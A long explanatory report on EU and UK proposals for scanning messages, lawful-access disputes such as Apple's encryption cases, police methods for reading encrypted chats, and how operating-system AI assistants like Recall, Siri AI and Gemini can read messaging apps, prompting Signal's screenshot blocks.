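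At least nine governments want the "full scope", which would allow services to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026 that the anoni.net digest summarises. Several other governments would leave out grooming, and some want known images only. France and Hungary insist on including grooming. France's representative presented the exclusion of encrypted content as a concession the governments had already made to Parliament.

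Spain's representative said that Spanish civil society groups had found more than 1,000 child sexual abuse videos on TikTok. This is a good argument for searching public posts, which few negotiators oppose. It is a weaker argument for searching private messages, because the groups could presumably find the videos without access to those messages. The Commission's representative added that legal uncertainty kept some companies from searching on a large scale throughout the EU. A permanent law would remove that uncertainty, but so would a narrower one if it were clear.

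Opponents reply that supporters have not shown that the results justify searching everyone. A representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, pointed out that the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning reached no clear conclusion on whether mass scanning was proportionate. Arrest figures would not settle the question without data on how many of the cases depended on detecting new images or grooming, how many innocent people the scanners flagged, and whether a targeted search would have found the same offenders.

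### The talks in December 2026

The Commission, Parliament and Council negotiate a joint text in meetings called trilogues. By June 2026 they had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the regulation, and Meister concluded that client-side scanning was probably excluded too.

Negotiators found it harder to agree on unencrypted private messages. At a trilogue on 29 September, they reached a deal on the tasks of the EU Centre but not on scanning. Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, credited this outcome to Parliament's firmness and pressure from civil society.

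Ireland, which had taken over the Council presidency, had suggested that services could search private messages only under a "search plan". The plan would apparently set out a service's detection technology and its safeguards against mistakes. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that even the German government's negotiators were unsure what the term meant. A plan could target specific parts of a service or, "where possible", individual users. Because one part of a large service may hold the messages of millions of people, this wording could permit something close to a general search.

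In late November Parliament's negotiators still insisted that services search only for known material, among specific users and with a judge's permission. According to the German cable, the Irish presidency had reached compromises with Parliament's lead negotiator, Javier Zarzalejos, but the negotiators for the other political groups would not support them. The presidency considered bringing in the leaders of those groups instead, but denied having contacted them.

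A leak on 1 December again put the protection of encrypted messages in doubt. Reuter reports that the German Bar Association warned that Ireland was proposing to remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association thinks this could let companies scan messages on users' devices before encrypting them. France's representative had presented the protection as a concession to Parliament, and the proposal would withdraw part of that concession.

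The negotiators were also discussing whether to combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft called the idea ridiculous, arguing that adding targeted measures to mass surveillance was not a compromise between the two.

The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate. On the eve of the meeting, Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, announced an open letter in which nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reports that the IWF, by contrast, told the Irish government that children's safety online was at risk unless the negotiators agreed "without delay".

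Reuter confirmed on the afternoon of 2 December that the ambassadors had met, but it remained unclear whether they had approved the mandate. The presidency hoped to finish the talks at the next trilogue, due on 8 December. If the talks fail, companies can still scan unencrypted messages under the interim regulation until April 2028.

### Whether the regulation would reach an AI assistant

The dispute over detection concerns hosting services and services that let people communicate with each other. An assistant that runs entirely on a phone fits neither description well, because it does not store the user's files on a company's server and the user is talking to a program rather than another person.

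A chatbot that runs on a server may count as a hosting service if it keeps the photos and documents that people upload, and a detection order might then cover those files. The order would not by itself let the company search the other messages on a user's phone.

An encrypted messaging app is a communication service, and the provisional deal excludes its encrypted messages. But if a user asks an assistant inside the app to summarize a group chat, and the app sends a readable copy of the chat to a server, lawyers could disagree about whether that copy still counts as end-to-end encrypted content. The same doubt applies to the exclusion in the interim regulation. The negotiators could resolve this by stating that the exclusion also covers copies a user's device makes for an assistant.

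Ireland's latest proposal would affect AI assistants more than the rest of the draft regulation. If the regulation no longer protected encrypted messages from voluntary scanning, a messaging company might choose to scan them on the phone, and it could use a model it had already installed there for an assistant. The Council's position would not require the company to scan. Parliament's position does include a duty to scan, but it exempts encrypted messages.

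Of the three institutions' positions, only the Commission's original proposal could have required services to scan encrypted messages. It let services choose the technology, so a company could have used an assistant's language model to comply with an order to detect grooming, which a hash list could not satisfy. A final text might come close to that requirement if the negotiators accepted broader detection orders and removed the protection of encryption from those orders. So far, Ireland has proposed removing that protection only from voluntary scanning.

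## Britain's plan to block nude images on children's phones

The EU regulation will not apply in Britain, which is planning its own law. The law would require phones and tablets to block nude images unless the user has proved they are an adult. Apple and Google would have to build a scanner into the operating system.

### From an ambition to a promised law

In December 2025 the British government published an action plan on violence against women and girls. Ministers wanted Britain to become the first country where children could not take, share or view nude images. A public consultation on children's lives online asked whether there should be a minimum age for sending such images. It closed in May 2026 with 116,211 responses. Jess Phillips resigned as a Home Office minister that month, partly over the prime minister's indecision on the plan, according to *Scanning the Screen*, a policy analysis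 by privacyx.

On 8 June Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to block nude images on children's devices. Otherwise, he would change the law to introduce fines and perhaps, as a last resort, criminal liability for executives. privacyx points out that the government had not yet published the consultation responses about nude images.

Both companies offered changes, but ministers wanted more. On 8 September, in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary promised a new law. A separate measure would require apps that children use to stop them from accessing or sharing nudity. Officials had instructions to start drafting the bill, but *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Nandy gave no timetable. If the companies build the protections in the meantime, the government will reconsider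 whether it needs the law.

Britain's Online Safety Act mostly regulates online services, not phones. In Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for online safety, answered a question about cloud storage and encrypted messages by saying that the Act did not require platforms to use client-side scanning.

### What the phones would have to do

The UK Government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* sets out three principles for the new law. The block must cover every feature of the device, including the camera and other companies' apps. It must be on by default, so parents do not have to do anything. It must lift only when an adult proves their age through a "robust" check.

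The phone would need a classifier, because a hash list cannot include a photo that has not been taken yet. When a child took a picture, the operating system would pass it to the classifier, and the camera would not save it if the classifier rated it likely to show nudity.

Pictures in other companies' encrypted apps are harder to check, because an app such as WhatsApp decrypts them itself. The operating system could check everything that appears on the screen, or each app could have it check pictures before displaying or sending them. Ministers have left the method to the companies. The separate duty on apps might encourage developers to cooperate.

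Apple and Google already offer some of what the government wants. Apple's Communication Safety now covers video as well as photos, and works in Messages, FaceTime, AirDrop and some apps from other companies. Apple introduced age checks in Britain in April 2026. Google Messages blurs nude images and warns teenagers about them, but according to Malwarebytes' *Children's phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026), it does not check video.

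Neither Apple nor Google blocks the taking or sending of nude images across the whole device, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*. To comply with the plan, they would have to extend their existing protections to the camera, web searches, file sharing and the remaining apps, and replace dismissible warnings with blocks that children can't turn off.

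The government cites HarmBlock, a program from the British company SafeToNet, as evidence that such blocking is possible. HarmBlock analyses pictures and live streams entirely on the phone, and stops the camera from taking nude pictures of children. But it works only on Android, and its code is not public, so outsiders cannot easily check how it works or how often it is wrong.

Accuracy would matter more than it does for Communication Safety, because a child could not override a mistaken block. Apple and Google have warned ministers about holiday photos and pictures sent to a doctor. For example, a 16-year-old with a rash might be unable to photograph it.

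Ministers also want the block on old phones, since many parents hand theirs down. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the House of Lords that a parent would only have to reset the phone, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). This would work only if the phone could run the software. Apple's existing detection for adults requires iOS 17, which about 10% of its devices worldwide don't have, and about 5% of Android devices are too old for Google's version.

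### Blocking a picture and reporting a person

The British plan has every part of a client-side scanning system, but it would block pictures without reporting them. The operating system would have access to decrypted content, the government would decide what to look for, and a classifier would check each picture. Apple and Google could not lawfully refuse to install the scanner, and children could not switch it off. Adults could switch it off, but those unwilling to prove their age would have their pictures scanned too.

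A mistaken block costs someone a picture, whereas a mistaken report could bring the police to their door. Suppose that ten million phones have the filter, that each checks 10,000 innocent pictures a year, and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Each user would have about ten innocent pictures blocked in a year. If the phones reported every flag, the authorities would receive

10,000,000 × 10,000 × 0.001 = 100,000,000

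false reports a year. That is nearly a thousand times as many reports as the National Crime Agency (NCA) received from the industry in 2021.

Many of the correct flags would not help the police either. A teenager looking at pornography would set off a nudity classifier, and so would one photographing themselves for a blackmailer. British law forbids creating, possessing or sharing indecent images of children, so a report might present the blackmailer's victim as a suspect.

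Blocking also makes it easier than reporting does for users to notice if the software starts looking for other images. If a future government added photos of protests to the list, people would find that they could not send them, whereas a phone could report the same photos without its owner noticing.

Making the filter report the pictures it blocks would take little programming. When it blocks a picture, the phone has both the picture and the owner's account details, and an ordinary software update could make it send them to a server. Apple designed a similar alert for parents in 2021.

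Dealing with the reports would take much more work. The NCA is setting up a body to receive reports of child sexual abuse from online services, but technical problems have delayed it, Phillips told Parliament in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Offences against Children*, 2025). The body would need far more staff to review reports from phones, or a classifier that made far fewer mistakes.

The government has also said companies must introduce the block without "collecting any data", which rules out reports for now. Malwarebytes doubts companies could meet this condition even without reporting, because executives who might face prosecution would want records to prove the system had worked. Those records might only count blocked images, but they could also identify users.

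A later law could drop the condition. Data protection rules might not prevent this, since they let a company process personal data when the law requires it. Parliament would have less chance to object if the original law let ministers change the requirements by regulation. If Abelson and colleagues are right about the government's existing powers, it might not need a new law. It has already used secret orders to demand access to Apple's encrypted backups.

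The government has a reason to want reports, because a block protects the child using the phone but does not replace the reports that police lose when a messaging service adopts encryption. In July 2025, Phillips said in a written answer on Parallel Parliament that end-to-end encryption without safeguards to maintain "proactive detection" of child sexual abuse would make it much harder to protect children.

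### The arguments for and against the plan

Children themselves take many of the sexual images of children that circulate online, often because someone has groomed or blackmailed them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) said that 91% of the abuse reports it recorded in 2024 contained such "self-generated" content. Nandy told MPs that 91% of the images were self-generated, which is a different claim because one report can contain many images. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the official record, marks a correction to that passage.

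The IWF also helps to run Report Remove, a service for children who want images of themselves taken down. The service received 19 reports of sexual blackmail in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Some of the increase may have come from more children learning about it. These cases are still a strong argument for acting early, because a block in the camera could stop a child from taking the picture.

The NSPCC, a children's charity, urged the government to act quickly, and most MPs who spoke about the plan in June supported it. The IWF had asked in an earlier briefing, *Westminster Hall debate on the impact of smartphones and social media*, for protections on devices to address encrypted apps as well. A scanner in the operating system could do this without giving the messaging company access to anything.

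None of these figures measures how many images the block would prevent. A child under pressure to send one might use a laptop or an older phone, and the government has not settled which devices the law would cover. The Conservative MP Julian Lewis asked what would stop a parent from letting a child use a phone under the parent's identity (Lewis, 2026, in *DCMS*). The block could still protect many children, but it could not fulfil ministers' promise to make nude images "impossible".

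The messaging company Signal opposed the plan on the day of the ultimatum. Signal's *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2026) argues that on-device scanning offers little reassurance because the government would decide what to scan for, "nudity today and political speech tomorrow". Signal expects governments to use such tools to report people automatically, and points to police agencies that have already sought similarly broad powers. It also objects that the plan would give Apple, Google and Microsoft more control over private information.

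Signal treats this expansion as inevitable, but no one can know that it is. Still, when Lord Young of Acton asked in the Lords how the government would guard against it, Lloyd answered only that the measure was for children's safety and that verified adults could switch it off. China's Green Dam is a worrying precedent because it was presented as a pornography filter but also blocked political content.

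The age check creates a separate privacy problem. ITIF, an American technology think tank, warns in *UK's Latest Online Safety Proposal Would Further Erode Privacy and Free Speech* (2026) that adults might have to give up their anonymity to share lawful pictures. It also asks whether children could still look at Michelangelo's David or anatomical drawings. ITIF proposes letting parents put a phone into a "child mode" before giving it to a child, so that other adults would not have to prove their age.

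A child mode would be better for adults' privacy, but it would miss children whose parents never turned it on. The government wants the block on by default for this reason, which means every adult who wants an unfiltered phone would have to prove their age. An age check that revealed only whether someone was over 18 would make this less intrusive, but adults who declined the check would still have the scanner on their phones.

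Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher at King's College London, told The Guardian that client-side scanning is "the least evil approach", according to The Next Web. This is reasonable if the alternative is to weaken encryption so that a server can examine everyone's pictures, because a block on the phone can leave the pictures there. But Olejnik added that the plan would create an infrastructure for scanning the content of messages.

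### Extending the block to adults

Within about two months of Nandy's announcement, Phillips called for devices to block child sexual abuse images, including in live streams, whoever was using them. News Made Clear's *Jess Phillips calls for devices to block child sexual abuse images* (2026) summarises a BBC report on the proposal. John Tanagho of the anti-trafficking organisation International Justice Mission said the technology could work without reporting anyone or undermining encryption, although it would not catch everything.

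On 1 December Nandy said the government was considering requiring such software on all smartphones, according to *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones* (Lynch, 2026). About 50 Labour MPs were reportedly among those asking for it. Ministers have not adopted the idea, but its progress supports the critics' prediction that a scanner for children's phones would lead to demands for a wider one.

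The extension would affect more people, and nobody could refuse it. The current plan lets adults switch off the filter because they can lawfully look at most nude images. Child abuse images are illegal for everyone, and a block on them would be pointless if offenders could switch it off by proving their age.

The software would also have a harder task, because for new images and live streams it would have to determine whether a naked person was a child and whether the scene was abusive. Parents photograph their children in the bath, and Big Brother Watch warns in *Former minister calls for device-level spyware on Britons' phones* (2026) that the software could censor innocent family photos.

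Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, also complains that blocking images would do nothing to bring abusers to justice. It wants better-funded, targeted policing instead, but a supporter of scanning could use the same complaint to argue that phones should report the images they detect. Blocking without reporting would be harder for a government to justify on an adult's phone, where a flagged image might point to an offender, than on a child's phone, where it often points to a victim.

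## How police already obtain messages that were sent encrypted

Police already read many messages sent through encrypted apps, without scanning software on anyone's phone. They usually get them from one end of the conversation, where a phone, a backup or a second device may hold a readable copy. Officials call legally authorised access to private data "lawful access".

Intercepting communications was simpler when people used landlines. CERT.at (2026), from Austria's computer emergency response team, gives the example of a Vienna court ordering the Austrian phone company to tap a line in the city. The provider of an encrypted messaging app may be in another country, and it cannot read the messages. Investigators can try to make a company create a way to read them, or look for plaintext that already exists.

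### The FBI's request to Apple in 2016

After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI had an iPhone used by one of the attackers, Syed Farook, but did not have its passcode. On 16 February 2016, without first hearing from Apple, a magistrate judge ordered the company to help. The order required Apple to write new software that would disable the phone's passcode protection, according to the law firm Weintraub's *Apple Argues It Should Not Be Compelled to Write Software* (2016).

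A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 combinations, so a computer can quickly try them all unless the phone limits the attempts. The new software would have removed those limits. The FBI could not have installed its own version, because an iPhone accepts system software only if it carries Apple's digital signature.

The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In 1977 the Supreme Court held that a court could use the Act to make a phone company help install a pen register, which records the numbers that someone dials. The company already used such devices for its own purposes. Courts applying that decision consider how closely a company is connected to the case, how heavily the order would burden it, and whether its help is necessary.

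On 25 February, Apple asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that the Act did not allow the government to "conscript and commandeer" the company (quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order*, 2016). Its chief executive, Tim Cook, accepted in a public message that the FBI meant well, but he objected to the company being forced "to build a backdoor into our products" (reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate*).

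The FBI wanted the software for a single phone with an unsympathetic owner, but Apple predicted that another prosecutor would ask for the same thing within days, according to ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order*. Apple told a court in New York that it had received nine other requests since October 2015, covering twelve devices.

The New York case concerned an iPhone belonging to Jun Feng, a suspected drug trafficker. The phone ran an older operating system, so Apple could unlock it without writing new software. Apple had been willing to unlock a phone if a court ordered it to in at least 70 earlier instances. This time the judge asked for Apple's views before ruling, and Apple objected.

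Orenstein (2016) refused the government's request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* on 29 February. The government read the All Writs Act as allowing any order that no other law prohibited. Orenstein replied that Congress had considered legislation to achieve the same result and had not adopted it, so a court should not use the Act to achieve it. He also found the burden on Apple unjustified. The authorities had held Feng's phone for more than a year before seeking a warrant to search it, and Feng had pleaded guilty by the time of the ruling.

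Apple had complained about having to write software, but Orenstein's reasoning protected it further, because he would not make the company use even an ability it already had. The government appealed on 7 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. It then dropped both cases after an outside party found a way into Farook's phone and someone supplied the passcode to Feng's.

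No higher court therefore decided in either case whether the Act can force a company to defeat its own security. A more specific law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, requires phone carriers to ensure their networks can be tapped. Orenstein thought this law arguably excuses a company like Apple from giving the help the government wanted.

### Britain's notice to Apple

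British law gives the government a more explicit power. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice. CADE's *Apple challenges UK order on access to encrypted iCloud data* explains that the notice can require the company to develop or maintain the ability to answer lawful requests for data, but does not itself authorise access to anyone's account. Investigators need separate legal authority for that. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received a notice.

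In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the UK home secretary had served a technical capability notice on Apple the month before. An April 2025 judgment by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, summarised the report. The dispute was over Advanced Data Protection, the optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud that Apple had announced when it abandoned its photo scanner.

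Without this feature, Apple holds the keys to most of what people store in iCloud, including phone backups. A message that was sent encrypted may therefore be in a backup that Apple can open for the police. With the feature on, Apple can't open the backup.

The *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) from FIPR, a British internet policy think tank, describes a blanket order covering Apple's users worldwide. Later in February, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off. According to a court document later reported by Computer Weekly, the notice covered all iCloud data, not just data under Advanced Data Protection. The document set out "assumed facts", not findings about what the notice required. The tribunal had asked the two sides to agree on these facts so that it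 could hear more of the case in public.

The American government objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Financial Times reported in October that Britain had replaced the notice with one aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple began another in July 2026. The civil liberties groups Privacy International and Liberty are pursuing their own case with two individuals.

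The government refused to confirm that any notice existed. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the tribunal's judges, describe a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but had forbidden the company to discuss the details with Congress.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the government's position and stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges found that confirming this would give adversaries no information they could not get elsewhere. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful. A full hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

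A government spokesperson responded that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". This is a fair description for customers who never turned on Advanced Data Protection. Apple had already lost that ability for customers who had turned it on, and could regain it only by building a way around the encryption or removing the feature.

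Martin writes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the feature in Britain. That could satisfy a notice about British users, but not the worldwide demand that newspapers first reported. Apple may not have had to write any software to break its encryption, but people in Britain have lost a protection that Apple still offers elsewhere, and their backups are more exposed to anyone who breaks into Apple's servers. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security, argued for openness on similar grounds, saying that a notice that can remove encryption from millions of people is not like a live police operation.

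### Signal messages in an iPhone's notifications

Investigators often don't need a company's help because the phone has already saved a readable copy of the messages. In April 2026, 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect’s Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* reported such a case from a trial in Texas over a July 2025 attack on an immigration detention centre, during which someone shot a police officer.

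The FBI recovered messages that one defendant received through Signal, even though the app was no longer on the phone. The iPhone had stored the text of incoming messages to show them as notifications. The FBI needed the phone to retrieve these copies but did not break Signal's encryption.

Signal lets users keep the text of messages out of notifications, but many people probably never change the setting. Deleting Signal also did not remove the copies, because Apple's operating system controlled them.

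Apple released a fix on 22 April. *About the security content of iOS 26.4.2 and iPadOS 26.4.2* (2026) describes a logging fault that could keep notifications on the device after they were marked for deletion. The update also deletes the copies phones had already saved. Apple's document does not mention the FBI, but *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages*, published by 404 Media, attributes the fix to 404 Media's reporting.

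American police generally need a warrant to search a phone they have seized, under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Riley v. California*. British police can generally examine a phone they have lawfully seized, and with a judge's permission can require its owner to disclose the passcode. Police in both countries can do this without asking the messaging company for help.

### Police computers linked to suspects' accounts

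Many messaging apps let people read their messages on a second device, such as a laptop. If police secretly link their own computer to a suspect's account, the app treats it as one of the suspect's devices. The police can then read the messages because they control one of the ends, although end-to-end encryption still keeps the messaging company from reading them.

German customs investigators began testing this kind of surveillance in late 2023 and have had permanent access to it since August 2025. According to an internal document published in *Immer mehr Polizei überwacht Messenger wie WhatsApp* (Meister, 2026), it has had considerable success against serious and organised crime.

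Germany's federal police have used device linking for longer, and not only against suspects. In January 2020, a couple giving evidence about their daughter lent officers their phones to let them look at her messages. The officers secretly linked the parents' WhatsApp accounts to a police computer, which let them read later messages too. Users can discover such surveillance by checking which devices are linked to their account.

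German police secretly linked a device to the Telegram account of a man suspected of selling doping drugs. He cut off their access within hours, but they had already copied about four months of his chats. A judge had authorised the surveillance only nine days earlier. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled in *3 StR 495/25* (2026) that secretly linking a device counts as "source interception", the German legal category for capturing messages before encryption or after decryption. Police more often carry out source interception with spyware.

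Under that category, the police may read only messages sent after the judge's order. To read older ones, they need authority for a full online search, which a special panel of judges can approve only for particularly serious crimes. The court excluded the older chats and overturned two of the man's nine convictions. Ordinary Telegram chats are not end-to-end encrypted, but the court also rejected an earlier decision that had treated linking a device to WhatsApp as an ordinary wiretap.

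The limit on older messages may be hard to respect. A newly linked device can receive past messages automatically, and *Polizei liest WhatsApp mit* (Hesse, 2026) reports that on Signal these may go back 45 days. Christian Rückert, a criminal law scholar, objects that investigators using an app's ordinary features can collect more than the law permits and could send messages from the suspect's account. German law requires technical measures to prevent the collection of older messages, so a promise not to read them would not be enough. The defence lawyer Gül Pinar, quoted in heise online's *BGH ruling*, says police have examined old messages in thousands of recent cases.

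In the United States, secretly reading new messages this way would probably require a wiretap order, which judges can grant only if ordinary methods have failed, seem unlikely to work or would be too dangerous. In Britain it would probably require a warrant for "equipment interference", the legal term for hacking, which an independent judicial commissioner must normally approve.

### Building access and using access that exists

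In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write new software, whereas investigators in the Texas and German cases used existing features of phones and apps. A warrant for records a company already stores, including an AI company, doesn't require it to build anything either. The British notice is closer to the FBI's demand because it restricts how Apple may design its products, even if Apple complies without writing any code.

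A company can therefore usually close an opening that it was never ordered to keep. Apple fixed the notification fault within weeks of the news reports, without asking any government. If the British notice requires what the government says it does, Apple cannot close the opening in its British customers' backups by offering them Advanced Data Protection again.

A company can also contest an order to build something, as Apple did in California. When investigators use a copy that already exists, the company may never hear about it. The suspect may be the first person able to object, perhaps only at trial.

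Yet a tool that a company builds to gain access in one case can be reused in later ones. If Apple had written the software for Farook's phone, prosecutors in later cases could have asked it just to adapt that software. Apple could still have contested those requests, but its argument that writing the software was too burdensome would have been much weaker.

Using existing copies of messages can give investigators a reason to leave security flaws open. Levy and Robinson, the British intelligence officials who later defended client-side scanning, wrote in 2018 that hacking a suspect's device was "completely at odds" with demands for governments to disclose every flaw they find. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* presents this as part of their case for a more open debate about lawful access. Their point is a good argument against relying on secret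 flaws, but it does not apply when a phone's owner has given the police the passcode.

The methods police used in these cases also reach far fewer people than scanning does. Investigators need a particular phone, account or backup, and usually legal authority to search it. They still see messages from people who aren't suspected of anything, since every conversation includes at least two people. But they have to choose someone to investigate first, whereas a scanner checks everyone's messages to find people to investigate.

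The police need a particular target, which limits how much they can learn but not how much each phone contains. In the Texas case, a feature that let the defendant see messages without opening the app preserved them after the app was gone. An AI assistant that stores summaries or copies of its user's chats could leave much more for the police to find on a seized phone, even if no government ever asked its developer for access.

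## Assistants built into the operating system, and Signal's attempts to shut them out

Apple, Google and Microsoft have added AI features to their operating systems that can read what other apps display. A messaging app has to give its decrypted text to the operating system to display it, so an assistant built into the operating system can read the same text without breaking any encryption. Signal has responded by blocking screenshots of its chats.

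### How an assistant reads another app

Phones normally prevent apps from reading each other's data, so a game cannot open Signal's stored messages. An assistant can get around this restriction in several ways.

The most direct way for an assistant to read messages is to capture the screen. The operating system takes a picture of whatever the user is looking at, or copies the text, and passes it to an AI model. The user allows this by turning on the assistant or one of its features. An app can ask the operating system to leave its window out of screenshots, but then users can't take screenshots of the app either.

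Notifications often contain the text of a message. On Android, Google's Gemini assistant can read them once the user turns on a setting called Device Assistance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, suspects that most people already have it on, because Gemini also needs it for basic tasks such as setting a timer, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026). Messaging apps can leave the text out of notifications, and Signal gives its users this option, but people then have to open the app to read their messages.

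Accessibility permissions let a program read the screen aloud or press buttons for people who cannot do so themselves. An AI agent from another company can ask the user for the same permissions. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker (2026), complains that agents such as Meta's Muse use these permissions as a "skeleton key". Starks (2026) notes in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting* that her post followed reports that Muse had read people's Signal messages. An app that hid its text from every accessibility function would also shut out blind people who use screen readers.

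Some apps provide an interface for assistants. This is the easiest route for a developer to close, because the developer can choose not to build the interface. Apple's assistant, Siri, can search another company's app if the developer has connected it to Spotlight, the iPhone's search feature. Gemini has a list of connected apps, and users choose which to turn on. Signal is not on the list because it does not support the connection.

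Messaging apps also keep messages and attachments as files on the device. The operating system controls access to these files, and on a computer the user can often let an agent read whole folders. An app can encrypt the files it stores, but it cannot protect a photo or document the user has saved elsewhere.

### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, a feature that takes screenshots of a PC every few seconds, extracts the text and stores the results in a searchable database on the computer. At one screenshot every five seconds, it could take 5,760 in an eight-hour day.

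Recall copies messages even when the user hasn't asked it a question. It may even keep messages that were supposed to disappear (Pogorelec, 2026, *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*).

Microsoft withdrew Recall after heavy criticism from security experts and brought it back about a year later. Users now had to opt in and sign in with Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN, according to Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall will fail to capture Signal chats*. Thurrott's *Signal Windows App Now Protects Conversations From Screenshots by Default* explains that they could also exclude particular apps and websites.

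These changes protect the PC's owner much better than they protect the people who message the owner. Someone who turns on Recall may be storing messages from people who never agreed to it and have no way of knowing. Microsoft already excluded browsers' private windows by default, and it could have done the same for encrypted messaging apps.

Recall's database might also help the police. In the Texas case, the iPhone had stored only the messages the defendant received. Recall could store both sides of a conversation and anything else on the screen. Investigators would still need the computer and a way past its sign-in.

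### Siri AI and Onscreen Awareness

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June as a new version of its assistant that could find information in a user's messages, emails and photos and take actions in other apps. Apple released it with iOS 27 on 14 September. Mac users in the EU can use it, but iPhone and iPad users there cannot yet, which Apple blames on EU regulators.

Siri AI can search an index of the user's content. The index stays on the device. Apple's example is finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message. Siri and Spotlight now share one interface, so a user who pulls down the screen to look for an app also invokes Siri, as Klosowski (2026) explains in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*.

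Another feature, Onscreen Awareness, lets Siri answer questions about what is on the user's screen. If a friend texts about a shared meal, the user can ask Siri what to bring. Apple describes Siri as reading the screen to answer a request, whereas Recall records it all the time.

Siri AI may process a request on the phone or send it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that Apple says it cannot see into. Nothing on the screen shows which it has used. Apple has offered a log of the requests that leave the device, but users have to turn it on. Klosowski (2026) writes in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* that EFF's main concern is that text from a secure messaging app could leave the phone without the user knowing.

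Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute does not store personal data after answering a request. Sharing data to improve Apple's AI models is optional, as Miller (2026) reports in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*. But the Siri app keeps a history of the user's conversations and copies it to their other devices through iCloud. If Siri quotes a message in an answer, the quotation may still be in that history after the original has disappeared.

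When Siri AI came out, neither users nor developers could stop Onscreen Awareness from reading a particular app. Six weeks later, iOS 27.2 added an Excluded Apps list. Once someone adds Signal to the list, they cannot ask Siri about anything on the Signal screen.

The same update let Siri AI read more elsewhere, including voicemails, Safari web history and photos attached to messages in Apple's own app. A user who had checked Siri's access in September would have had to check it again in October.

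### Gemini Intelligence on Android

Google is building Gemini into Android under the name Gemini Intelligence. Gemini can already order food and book rides through other companies' apps, according to *Signal is blocking screenshots* (Keverenge, 2026).

Gemini's screen context feature lets it look at the screen automatically when the user asks about something there, so the user does not have to share a screenshot. Its settings have separate switches for the text on the screen and for a picture of it, but each switch applies to every app. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) explains that a user therefore cannot set Gemini to read recipes automatically but never private messages. With both switches off, the user still has a manual option for asking about the screen.

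Google has been less clear than Apple about what happens to this text. EFF looked at an earlier version of Gemini, which could read notifications if the user allowed it, and found nothing in Google's documentation about whether Google received the text of those notifications or how long it kept them. When EFF asked, Google replied that it "builds technical data protections that safeguard user data". EFF concluded that no technical barrier prevented Google from reading the text.

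Google was clearer about what users typed or said to Gemini. By default it stored these conversations indefinitely, human reviewers could read them, and Google used them to improve its products. If a user turned off the history, Google still kept new conversations for 72 hours. If the same rules apply to Gemini's current screen features, a Signal message could be stored in a Google account when someone asks Gemini what it means.

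### Signal's screenshot blocks

Signal acted first against Recall. In May 2025, it began marking its window with a Windows setting that video companies use to stop people from taking screenshots of films. Screenshots of Signal on Windows 11, including Recall's, now come out blank. jlund (2025) argues in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that Microsoft left Signal no other option because it gave developers no specific way to keep their apps out of Recall.

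On 20 November 2026 Whittaker announced similar protection for phones. On iOS 27, a setting called Block Siri AI prevents screenshots inside Signal and hides chats in the app switcher. The setting is on by default, according to *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026). When Pogorelec took a screenshot to test the protection, the image showed only Signal's logo on a white background.

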